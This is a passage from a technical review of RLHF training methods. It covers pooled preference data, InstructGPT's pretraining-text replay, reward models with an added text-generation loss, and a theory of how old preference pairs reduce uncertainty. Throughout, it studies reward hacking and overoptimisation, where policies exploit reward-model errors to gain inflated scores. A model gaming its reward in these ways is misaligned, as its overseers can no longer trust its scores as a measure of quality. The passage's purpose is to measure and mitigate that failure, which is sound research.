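A separate experiment provides better evidence. The team split the first two phases of data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The team noted that this test would not reveal errors shared by both models.

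Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a lack of high-scoring examples. To address this, they trained the best policy they could, collected comparisons of its responses, mixed these with all their existing pairs, and trained new reward models and new policies. They repeated this cycle and called the process iterated online RLHF.

This is pooled retraining, and the older data remained the majority. Only 19% of the helpfulness pairs in the final pool came from the online phase.

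The team worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so labels on the latest policy would cover a narrow range. They therefore showed crowdworkers responses from several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and from different rounds. They said this only partly solved the problem. It still broadens coverage without relying on old labels, because crowdworkers give new judgements on the older policies' responses.

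The team took the fall from 74% to 67% as good news. The final reward model also gave higher scores to responses from the later phases, so crowdworkers were presumably choosing between better responses that were harder to tell apart. That explanation seems right but may be incomplete, because the online phase also had the fewest training pairs, and the older pairs may have made the model less accurate on the newest ones. Training a reward model on the online pairs alone would have helped to settle this. A score above 67% on the online test set would have indicated that the older pairs were hurting accuracy, and a score below 67% that they were helping.

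When the team mixed OpenAI's public summary comparisons into the reward model's training data, accuracy did not fall on either the summaries or Anthropic's own pairs, which suggests that any such harm was small. This was the team's closest experiment to what Meta did later, and the result is consistent with Meta's report of no negative transfer.

The other result concerns sources that conflict. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa, but large models performed well when trained on both. Giving harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Negative transfer may be mostly a problem for small reward models, although forum votes and summaries could conflict with an assistant's labels in ways this test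 didn't cover.

### Newer pairs at equal size

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with online data to those trained on the first two phases alone. The comparison wasn't fair, because the online run had about 20% more data, better reinforcement learning settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations.

So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled version. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 base pairs and another on about 15,000 each of base, rejection-sampled and online pairs, using only helpfulness data. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with the same settings. Crowdworkers compared snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one trained against the mixed-data reward model.

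Replacing about 29,000 base pairs with newer ones, while holding the total constant, produced a better policy. This is good evidence that newer data help for reasons other than quantity. People judged the policies' responses, so the result doesn't depend on a reward model's scores.

It's less clear what made the newer pairs better. Only half of them came from RLHF policies, while the other half were selected responses from much the same model that produced the base pairs. The labelling may also have improved, since Anthropic's pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and the team thought its quality had probably risen. The prompts also differed. Each policy trained partly on prompts from its own reward model's pairs, so the mixture's policy also trained on prompts from newer conversations.

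The comparison's main gap on whether to keep old data is that both reward models trained on base pairs, one on 44,000 and the other on 15,000. The result is consistent with the 15,000 base pairs in the mixture having been valuable, useless or mildly harmful. Anthropic had enough labels to test this with a third training set of the same size, made of 22,000 rejection-sampled pairs, 22,000 online pairs and no base pairs. If the policy from that set had lost to the mixture's policy, that would have been evidence for keeping the oldest round.

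Even that would not have matched the choice developers face, which is whether to use the new pairs alone or add the old pairs, whose labels they have already paid for. Researchers have since compared those two options in a simulation of four rounds.

Pooling did not eliminate inflated scores either. The final reward model, trained on all three phases, still predicted that crowdworkers would like the later snapshots considerably more than they did. Bai and colleagues traced much of the gap to distribution shift in the conversations. The reward model scored single replies to conversations that other models had held, whereas the crowdworkers talked with the snapshots themselves. Overoptimisation may explain some of the rest. It is impossible to tell whether the older pairs reduced or worsened it without a matching run on the newest pairs alone.

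## InstructGPT: pretraining text mixed into the policy's updates

In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. It mixed some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the policy's training instead of adding old data to the reward model's training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) named this method PPO-ptx. Unlike Meta, OpenAI published comparisons with and without the old data.

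### Two gradients in one update

PPO-ptx trains the policy to maximise this objective:

objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average, over customers' prompts x and the policy's own responses y, is of the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty. The penalty's coefficient β is 0.02, and the starting model is the supervised fine-tuned model π_SFT. The second average is over pretraining texts z, which the reward model never scores. The term log π(z) is the log-probability the policy assigns to a text, which is the next-token loss with its sign reversed. The coefficient γ weights the second average. OpenAI set it to 27.8 for PPO-ptx and to zero for a set of comparison models, which it called PPO.

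One update went as follows:

1. The policy wrote responses to 512 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program split them at random into eight minibatches of 64.
2. For one minibatch, the program computed the PPO gradient, which is the change in the policy's parameters that makes high-scoring responses more likely.
3. It then computed the gradient that makes a random sample of pretraining texts more likely, multiplied it by 27.8 and added it to the PPO gradient.
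4. The optimiser changed the parameters once, using the sum.

OpenAI used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes, where an episode is one prompt with one response. This meant about 512 texts for each minibatch and about 2 million over the full run of 256,000 episodes. Using more texts makes the estimate of their gradient less noisy but doesn't give them more weight, which γ sets. With only four times as many texts as episodes, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32 times as many, human ratings looked better in preliminary experiments, but training took several times as long. Eight was a compromise that doubled the training time. Even so, training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

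Pretraining text also made up 10% of the training mixture when OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations, the step before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues tried 0%, 10% and 50%, and 10% stood out in human ratings of the final policies, although they thought the choice mattered little. Both the PPO and PPO-ptx policies started from models fine-tuned with 10% pretraining text, so a difference between them reflects the text added during reinforcement learning.

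Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing generic pretraining text into fine-tuning can improve performance on the new task as well as protect old abilities. In controlled tests with 150-million-parameter models, the added text made the new task's data up to 1.87 times as efficient during fine-tuning. In 8-billion-parameter models, it raised success at web navigation by 4.5%.

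### How much ability the text restored

OpenAI's first RLHF runs had made its models worse at some standard language tasks, including SQuADv2, which asks questions about a passage, and DROP, which asks questions that require reasoning about the numbers in a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called the loss of ability from aligning a model an "alignment tax". They worried that a high tax would encourage people to use unaligned models that were more capable.

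The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. The HellaSwag score is the percentage of correct answers. The other scores measure overlap with a correct answer or a reference translation. The last column shows how much of the drop in score from GPT-3 to PPO was recovered with PPO-ptx.

| Task | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
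| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | all |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 | all |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | all |

Without worked examples in the prompt, the recovery was smaller, at 78% on SQuADv2, 69% on translation and only 15% on DROP. A separate model that OpenAI had only fine-tuned on demonstrations scored 15.8 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3 and 15.2 for PPO-ptx, so most of the DROP loss may have come from fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. In that case, replaying pretraining text during reinforcement learning would have had to restore an ability the model had mostly lost, rather than preserve it.

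Mixing in pretraining text slowed the loss of benchmark performance but did not fully prevent it. When OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for twice as many episodes as usual, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

Pretraining text also made runs less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run above a certain learning rate diverged.

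Mixing in pretraining text also seems to have worsened some results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. With a plain question prompt, the largest PPO model gave answers that were both true and informative 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the largest PPO-ptx model. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the figures were 52.4% and 28.5%. Web text repeats many common misconceptions, so more training on it may have brought some of them back. But with instructions to answer carefully and decline if unsure, PPO-ptx did better than PPO at the two larger sizes.

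Ouyang and colleagues found that adding pretraining text caused no large change in labellers' preferences on ordinary requests. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, the larger models trained with pretraining text (PPO-ptx) did slightly worse than those trained without it (PPO). The largest InstructGPT model, which used PPO-ptx, still beat GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons.

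### Choosing γ, and trying a larger KL penalty instead

On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, setting γ to 20 or more restored the SQuADv2 and DROP scores. Raising γ also lowered the reward model's score on held-out prompts, since it improved the policy's text prediction but reduced its reward. OpenAI found that a γ of 27.8 worked well at every model size from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

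A stronger KL penalty, which needs no pretraining text, did not keep the policy from forgetting when Ouyang and colleagues tested it as a simpler alternative. They set γ to zero and raised β as high as 2.0, 100 times its usual value. They measured the penalty against the original GPT-3, so that it pulled the policy towards the model whose abilities they wanted to restore. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover, and the reward model's score fell sharply.

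This makes sense because the penalty compares the two models only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts, and only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification or question answering. A policy could stay close to GPT-3 on requests for stories and slogans while getting worse at finding an answer in a passage. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing, so training on it pushes the policy to keep abilities that customers' prompts rarely exercise.

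### Whether the text limits reward hacking

Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model, and added pretraining text to fix the drops in performance on public tasks. They did not claim that the pretraining text reduced reward hacking.

Any protection from the pretraining text would be indirect, because the text doesn't correct the reward model. It would come from the policy using the same parameters to predict web pages and to write responses, and it would be weakest against errors that look like ordinary prose. A long, confident and wrong answer reads much like many web pages, so a policy can learn to give such answers without getting worse at predicting text.

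One of OpenAI's experiments suggests that pretraining text gives only weak indirect protection against overoptimisation. The team kept the text in the mixture, varied the KL penalty coefficient β, and asked people to rate the responses. Ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with β at zero. If pretraining text alone had been enough to prevent overoptimisation, removing the KL penalty should have done little harm. The text may still have helped somewhat, since the experiment doesn't show how much worse the ratings would have been without either the text or the penalty.

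The results for γ are consistent with that. As OpenAI raised γ, the reward model's score fell, but human ratings stayed about the same. The lost reward may therefore have been worth nothing to people, as one would expect if some of it came from exploiting errors. The change in real quality may also have been too small to show up in the ratings. OpenAI could have tested this by asking labellers to compare a PPO policy and a PPO-ptx policy with the same reward-model score. A clear preference for the PPO-ptx policy would have meant that its score was less inflated. Without that comparison, the measured benefit is that the policy keeps old abilities.

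### Later tests gave mixed results

Other teams soon adopted the extra term. The recipe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) includes a pretraining loss to reduce the alignment tax, citing InstructGPT. Alibaba's Qwen team also used one, and reported in its *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) that too large a coefficient made it considerably harder for the policy to learn which responses the reward model scored highly, while too small a coefficient did little to reduce the tax.

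The Qwen team also found that, with its reward model, the KL penalty was enough to prevent losses in common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. The penalty might still not be enough for code and mathematics. The team used a KL coefficient of 0.04, twice InstructGPT's usual value, although the two are hard to compare because they depend on the scale of the rewards. OpenAI had raised its own coefficient by much more than a factor of two and failed to fix reading comprehension. So whether a developer needs pretraining text seems to depend on the starting model, the prompts and the reward model, and a γ that works for one project may be wrong for another.

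Anthropic had even less need to mix pretraining text into the policy's updates. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of post-training that RLHF without this text lowered the benchmark scores of Anthropic's smaller models but raised those of its 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all evaluations.

In OpenAI's results, RLHF without pretraining text lowered benchmark scores even in the largest model. The SQuADv2 score with worked examples fell by 10.8 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 10.0 points in the 6-billion one and 17.8 points in the 175-billion one. The largest model also lost the most on DROP and translation. The choice of benchmark may partly explain the size of these losses, since the largest model lost much less on HellaSwag, where it chose among given endings, than on tasks where it had to write the answer.

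*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) challenged replay most directly, by comparing it with model averaging, which needs no old data. The averaged model has parameters (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ is the model's parameters before RLHF, θ is its parameters after, and α is between 0 and 1. A developer can calculate this in one step after training and try several values of α without retraining.

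Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its pretraining data are public. They trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, mostly with rejection sampling. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension worsened steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. They then added pretraining text, in amounts ranging from a quarter to four times the size of the RLHF data.

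Replay balanced reward against retained ability better than averaging did on reading comprehension, but worse on common-sense questions and translation. In a separate test with PPO, a larger KL penalty also reduced forgetting, but less efficiently than averaging did. With α at 0.2, averaging reduced forgetting without lowering reward.

Lin and colleagues think replay fell short because it covered too little of the pretraining data. Their largest replay sample, about 400 million tokens, was only 0.03% of that data, so texts that exercise a given ability may have been rare or missing. This suggests that developers should choose replay text to match the abilities they want to keep, instead of drawing it at random.

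The result is weaker evidence against PPO-ptx itself. OpenAI replayed about 2 million texts of up to roughly 2,000 tokens each, which could be ten times as many tokens as Lin's team used. It also trained a much larger model and used PPO throughout. But averaging takes so little compute that a developer who only wants to reduce forgetting should probably try it first. Like replay, averaging doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

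### Current recipes use chosen text

Some later developers have kept the extra term but computed it on different text. Moonshot AI trained its trillion-parameter Kimi K2 mostly with rewards that a program can check, and used the model's own comparisons of its responses for tasks such as creative writing. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it added a "PTX loss" on hand-selected, high-quality samples to keep the model from forgetting valuable data and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot wrote that this substantially improved generalisation across domains, but its description of the method includes no coefficient for the loss and no comparison with training without it.

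Moonshot dealt with reward hacking separately, writing some of the rules K2 used to judge its own responses specifically to eliminate it. K2 got its initial ability to judge from a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge on fresh responses to tasks with checkable answers.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) does not mention a PTX loss in its description of reinforcement learning. The published objective contains only the reward and a penalty on large changes to the policy. Moonshot may have dropped the PTX loss, but the formula alone doesn't establish this, because the formula for K2 also omitted the loss and a separate paragraph described it. To reduce reward hacking in K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative sets of criteria in its reward models.

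Developers who build on someone else's model often have no pretraining data to replay. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes its PTX loss, meant to prevent forgetting, on supervised fine-tuning data instead. The formula looks almost the same as InstructGPT's, but its effect is probably different. Fine-tuning data consist of prompts with good responses, so the loss pulls the policy towards those responses on the kind of prompt the reward model scores. This could restrain reward hacking more directly than training on web pages does. However, it protects abilities that the fine-tuning data don't exercise less well, and is more likely to keep the policy from improving on the demonstrations.

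Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and treat reinforcement learning as one more source of training text. Their method ignores wrong answers and trains on correct ones with the ordinary next-token loss, weighting each by one divided by the share of attempts that succeeded. If 4 of 16 attempts at a puzzle are right, each of the four counts four times. Pretraining text and new answers then share a single loss, and the developer chooses the fraction of tokens from each instead of setting γ.

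In tests on reasoning puzzles with a 124-million-parameter model, this approach gave higher accuracy than training in separate stages with the same total computing. The old data were mainly worked solutions to related puzzles, mixed in throughout reinforcement learning. The gain therefore supports keeping relevant demonstrations, but is little evidence about general pretraining text.

### How much reinforcement learning forgets

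Whether the extra term is still worth including depends on how much a policy forgets without it. Most recent studies of forgetting use checkable rewards, so their policies have no learned reward model to exploit.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and found that gains on a new task consistently came with substantial forgetting under supervised fine-tuning, but with less under reinforcement learning. The KL divergence from the original model predicted the amount of forgetting for both methods. But a larger KL penalty won't necessarily repair a particular performance loss, as OpenAI's failure with SQuADv2 showed.

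The advantage may come from the responses rather than the algorithm. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning to responses that a model had produced during reinforcement learning. This matched reinforcement learning's performance, with much less forgetting than usual. If the responses are the cause, a policy that trains on its own responses already has some of the protection that OpenAI wanted from pretraining text.

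*Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that open-source reasoning models had become worse at perception and at staying faithful to their sources. It also notes that, as OpenAI's experiment had suggested, a KL penalty computed on the current task doesn't guarantee that a model keeps broader knowledge. Its method replays data from other areas and adjusts the weight of each objective during training. In vision-language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, this preserved general abilities and improved reasoning.

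A policy can even forget problems from the task it is training on. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Once all the responses to a prompt are correct, none is better than the rest, so the prompt no longer affects training. Updates for other prompts can then gradually undo what the policy learned about that prompt. When the team made retention an explicit training goal, the policy forgot less and its accuracy kept rising with the same number of sampled responses.

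Preventing forgetting doesn't always produce a better model. In the experiments in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a language model gradually lost the ability to follow the instructions that its training method relied on, and scores eventually fell to zero in every run. Adding penalties for moving away from the original model prevented the collapse and allowed longer training, but the longer runs showed little improvement over runs that were stopped early.

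## A text-generation loss kept in the reward model

InstructGPT mixed pretraining text into the policy's updates. A developer can also add a text-generation loss to the reward model, hoping that a model that can still write will judge unfamiliar responses better. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test of this idea. Its design, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), uses no old data by default because it computes the added loss on the chosen responses in the preference pairs.

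### How a new score head can distort old features

A language model represents a text as hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. Its final layer, the language head, turns these into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually replace the language head with a score head whose weights start random.

At first the score head's output is unrelated to quality. Training reduces the loss partly by correcting the head and partly by changing the hidden states to suit it. The changes to the hidden states fit the training pairs, but they can damage pretrained features that the model would need on other kinds of text. Yang and colleagues took this idea, called feature distortion, from Kumar and colleagues, who studied it in 2022 in theory and on computer vision tasks.

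To check for distortion in reward models, they compared ordinary training with a version that froze the language model and trained only the score head. With 8,000 preference pairs, the frozen model was right on 68.8% of pairs from HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test set on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 65.1% for the ordinary one. The two were level on human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions, which were also unfamiliar. With 40,000 pairs or more, ordinary training beat freezing on both test sets. The evidence for distortion therefore comes from one of the two test sets, and only when preference data were scarce.

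### The combined loss

GRM keeps the language head and attaches the score head to the same hidden states. Training minimises

total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one. Yang and colleagues tried three text losses:

- **SFT:** −log σ(β log π(chosen | x)), which makes the chosen response more probable under the language head.
- **DPO:** the ordinary DPO loss on both responses, with the original model as the reference.
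- **DPO without a reference model:** the same loss with the reference probabilities left out, which saves memory.

β was 0.1 and α was 0.01, or 0.001 when the score head was a single layer. The SFT version took the least compute and, with 40,000 pairs, was the most accurate on the three main test sets, so it became the default.

The sigmoid in this loss makes less difference than it seems to. Suppose the fuller fridge summary has 40 tokens, each with a log-probability of −2. With β at 0.1, β log π is −8 and the text loss is almost exactly 8, which is β times the ordinary next-token loss. With α at 0.01, the text loss adds 0.08 to the total, compared with about 0.69 from the preference loss when the two scores are equal. A weight of 0.01 on this loss therefore works much like 0.001 on the ordinary one. Yang and colleagues found that the ordinary loss at 0.001 did about as well as their version.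 At 0.005, with 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 80.7% to 72.4%, close to the 70.3% of a reward model without a text loss.

They also offered a theoretical motivation. Suppose a developer wants a reward model that fits the labels but leaves little for an adversarial policy to gain:

minimise: preference loss + γ × max over π of [ average r(x, y) − β KL(π, π_ref) ]

The best policy for the expression in brackets is the starting model reweighted by exp(r/β), a result that DPO also uses. Substituting this policy and fixing the average score of the chosen responses at zero turns the second term into an SFT loss, which falls as the policy gives the chosen responses more probability.

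In the derivation, the scores alone determine the adversarial policy, but GRM applies the loss to a separate language head that shares only the hidden states. Yang and colleagues also tested a simplified loss that directly raises the scores of chosen responses. With 40,000 pairs, it raised accuracy on familiar pairs by 0.7 points and lowered it on RewardBench by 1.3. GRM's benefit therefore probably comes from keeping the language head working rather than from the adversarial argument.

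### More help on unfamiliar pairs

The main experiments used two base models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the Gemma reward models and uses the SFT version of GRM. Only the Unified-Feedback test pairs resemble the training data.

| Training pairs | Test set | Plain reward model | GRM | Gain |
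|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 66.1 | 69.0 | 2.9 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 65.1 | 71.9 | 6.8 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.7 | 69.8 | 2.1 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 71.5 | 2.7 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 78.7 | 8.4 |
| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 | 3.9 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 72.1 | 73.2 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 73.4 | 79.8 | 6.4 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 71.2 | 73.4 | 2.2 |

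GRM fits the familiar pairs at least as well as the plain model at every training-set size. Its advantage shrinks as the training data increase, but on HHH-Alignment it is still more than 6 points with 400,000 pairs. On both unfamiliar test sets, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beats the plain model trained on 400,000.

For the Mistral models, the benefit of the text loss depends more on the amount of data. On RewardBench, the text loss raised average accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs, but only from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. These figures are for a GRM with a single-layer score head like the plain model's, so a larger head can't explain the gain.

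An ensemble of three plain reward models, which takes about three times as much compute to train, performed closer to GRM. With 400,000 pairs, the Gemma ensemble scored slightly higher than GRM on MT-Bench and lower on HHH-Alignment.

Yang and colleagues also trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a larger public dataset, instead of the small added matrices they had trained in their main experiments. This model scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for another team's reward model built from the same base model and data, though some of the difference could come from other training settings. Yang and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the text loss would help much larger reward models.

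### Chosen responses or pretraining text

GRM's default text loss uses the responses in the preference data, so it is not pretraining replay. It preserves an old ability without training on old examples. Its success is therefore no evidence that developers should keep old preference pairs, and only indirect evidence for keeping pretraining text. GRM suits developers who have no pretraining data to replay.

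The choice of text also affects what the hidden states represent. Training on chosen responses keeps the hidden states useful for generation and helps them represent the kind of writing the reward model has to score. But if those responses come from much older models, the loss adapts the hidden states to writing that the current policy may no longer produce.

Yang and colleagues partly separated the two effects by replacing the chosen responses with the same number of samples from RedPajama, an open pretraining dataset of web pages, scientific papers and books. With 400,000 pairs, this version scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment and 74.3% on MT-Bench, about the same as the default's 79.8% and 73.4%. Text with no information about the preferences gave nearly the whole benefit, which supports the idea that preserving pretrained features helps.

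With 40,000 preference pairs, adding the pretraining text raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 74.5%, half the gain from adding the chosen responses. On MT-Bench, the two did equally well. Relevant text seems to matter more when preference data are limited. The comparison measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a reward model trained with pretraining text is harder to exploit.

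### Policies trained against GRM

Yang and colleagues simulated human judges with a gold reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on all of Unified-Feedback. They trained GRM and the other reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. These reward models then guided a 2-billion-parameter policy, and the gold model scored the results.

They first tried best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the response it scores highest. They raised n from 1 to 405. The KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5 at n = 405. Gold scores under some of the other reward models levelled off or fell once the divergence passed 4, at about 150 responses per prompt, but kept rising under GRM. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, GRM reached a gold score of 1.5 and the plain model reached 0.5.

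When the policy was trained with PPO against the plain reward model, its gold score began to fall early in training while the plain model's score rose, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. With GRM, both scores rose. GPT-4o then compared the final policies on 100 prompts. With the Gemma reward models, it preferred the policy trained against GRM on 68 prompts and the one trained against the plain model on 27. With the Mistral reward models, the counts were 73 and 21.

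In one test prompt, a beginner wants to launch a simple diamond-shaped kite in low wind. The policy trained against the plain reward model described the conversation and advised the user to research wind conditions. A policy trained against the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models repeated a few meaningless words. The GRM policy gave step-by-step instructions, but so did the policy trained on the ensemble's average score.

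This is more direct evidence about reward hacking than Meta gave for its public pairs. But Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, and the benefit may be smaller with one. The gold model was also no larger than the bigger reward models it evaluated, and it shared a base model with them, so it could have missed some of their errors.

They then repeated the experiments after randomly reversing a quarter of the training labels. Most of the other reward models overoptimised more severely. GRM's gold score peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. One reason may be that the SFT loss is still useful on a mislabelled pair, because the worse response it trains on is usually still fluent text. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that random reversals may not resemble real labelling errors. If labellers consistently prefer longer answers, for example, the SFT loss would train on those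 answers too and would not correct the preference.

### Similar designs, and a failed replication

Some reward models before GRM also had an added text loss. Askell and colleagues needed a next-token term to make their public preference pairs useful. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes models that judge solutions to maths problems and train on an equal mix of language data and verification data, with both losses at full weight.

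In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) also kept the language head but added a DPO loss. They trained a separate model on each of five preference datasets and tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Average accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.1% with the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 and by 3 to 5 points with two versions of Mistral.

The results on unfamiliar data were less consistent. On related parts of RewardBench, adding the DPO loss changed scores by anywhere from −6.9 to +32.8 points, depending on the base model and training set. The average gains were 6.8 and 7.8 points for the Mistral models and 1.7 for Phi-2. The paper lists 8.35 for Phi-2, but that is the sum of the five changes. For the stronger Mistral model, most of the average gain came from a single training set.

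A reward model can keep its language head and still compute scores with a dedicated score head, as GRM and HAF-RM do. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards derived from a model's own token probabilities, as in DPO, tend to generalise worse than those from such a head, even with the same data and loss.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to GRM in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained Gemma reward models on 40,000 Unified-Feedback pairs with the text loss at weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. Average accuracy on RewardBench ranged from about 45% to 65% and was below the plain reward model's at every weight. They argue that training becomes unstable because predicting text and predicting preferences are conflicting objectives.

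Three of those weights are at or above 0.1, which Yang and colleagues had already found too high. Their formula doesn't allow the largest two, because the preference loss vanishes at 1 and changes sign at 10, so Zhang's team must have combined the losses differently for those weights. The teams disagree about 0.01. If Zhang and colleagues applied that weight to the ordinary next-token loss, it was about ten times too strong, but they said they followed the original implementation closely. These results suggest that the text loss needs careful tuning, but not that it generally makes reward models worse.

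Their policy experiments are harder to dismiss. When the training pairs and policy prompts both came from Unified-Feedback, as in the original study, GRM's gold score under PPO rose quickly and then declined. They also trained reward models on a different dataset, Skywork, and kept the Unified-Feedback prompts. In that setup, GRM's gold score with Gemma rose under PPO but fell under best-of-n sampling as n increased. With Mistral, neither GRM nor the plain model showed clear reward hacking. So the text loss doesn't reliably prevent overoptimisation in small reward models, even in a setting close to the one where it first succeeded.

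Zhang and colleagues proposed a different auxiliary loss, which trains the reward model to also predict ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from the same hidden states. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to GRM's in 69.5% of 500 comparisons. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because their reward model trains on additional human ratings. These provide information about what makes a response good, which a text loss can't do. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) similarly criticises GRM for learning only from labels on whole responses, which don't show which part of a response was better.

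In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build the score from a small number of active, non-negative factors to make it harder for the model to rely on features such as length or style.

The two objectives do not always conflict in later work. In *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on reward models for images, adding a language loss made the preference loss converge faster and more steadily.

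## Hybrid preference learning: what theory says old data contribute

Old preference pairs, unlike GRM's text loss, contain information about what people prefer, and theorists have tried to work out how much that information adds once newer pairs exist. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) based the theoretical model in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* on Llama 2's practice. In this setting, which they call hybrid learning, a developer starts with a fixed set of offline pairs and keeps it while batches of new labels arrive.

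### How pairs reduce uncertainty

The model describes each response y to a prompt x by a list of d numbers, its features φ(x, y). It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x, y) = θ₁φ₁(x, y) + θ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + θ_dφ_d(x, y)

The developer has to estimate the weights θ from labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. In a real reward model, the hidden states would roughly correspond to the features and the score head to the weights.

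A label compares two responses, so it provides information only about features on which they differ. If two summaries are equally long, a preference between them reveals nothing about length. Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. The covariance matrix adds up these differences over all n pairs:

Σ = λI + z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + z_nz_nᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant that keeps Σ invertible when data are scarce. The uncertainty of any direction v in feature space is then

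u(v) = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The quantity u(v) is small when many pairs differ along v. With high probability, if the features of two responses differ by v, the error in the estimated gap between their rewards is at most c × u(v). The factor c depends on the number of features and the range of rewards, but not on the direction of v.

Suppose summaries have two features, readability and completeness. The summaries in each old pair come from a weak model and differ only in readability. The current policy always writes readable summaries, so those in each new pair differ only in completeness. There are 99 old pairs and 24 new ones, each with a difference of size 1, and λ is 1. Σ then has 1 + 99 = 100 and 1 + 24 = 25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives uncertainties of 1/√100 = 0.1 for readability and 1/√25 = 0.2 for completeness.

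| Pairs in the training set | Uncertainty about readability | Uncertainty about completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 99 old, 24 new | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 24 old, 24 new | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 24 new | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Dropping the old pairs raises the uncertainty about readability from 0.1 to 1.0. The reward model could then overrate a garbled summary by up to ten times as much, and a policy trained against it could learn to write garbled summaries. No new pair contains a garbled summary, so the new labels would not reveal the problem. Labellers would see it in the next round, but only after the developer had wasted a round of training. Keeping only a quarter of the old pairs would prevent most of the increase in uncertainty, so a developer may not need to keep them all.

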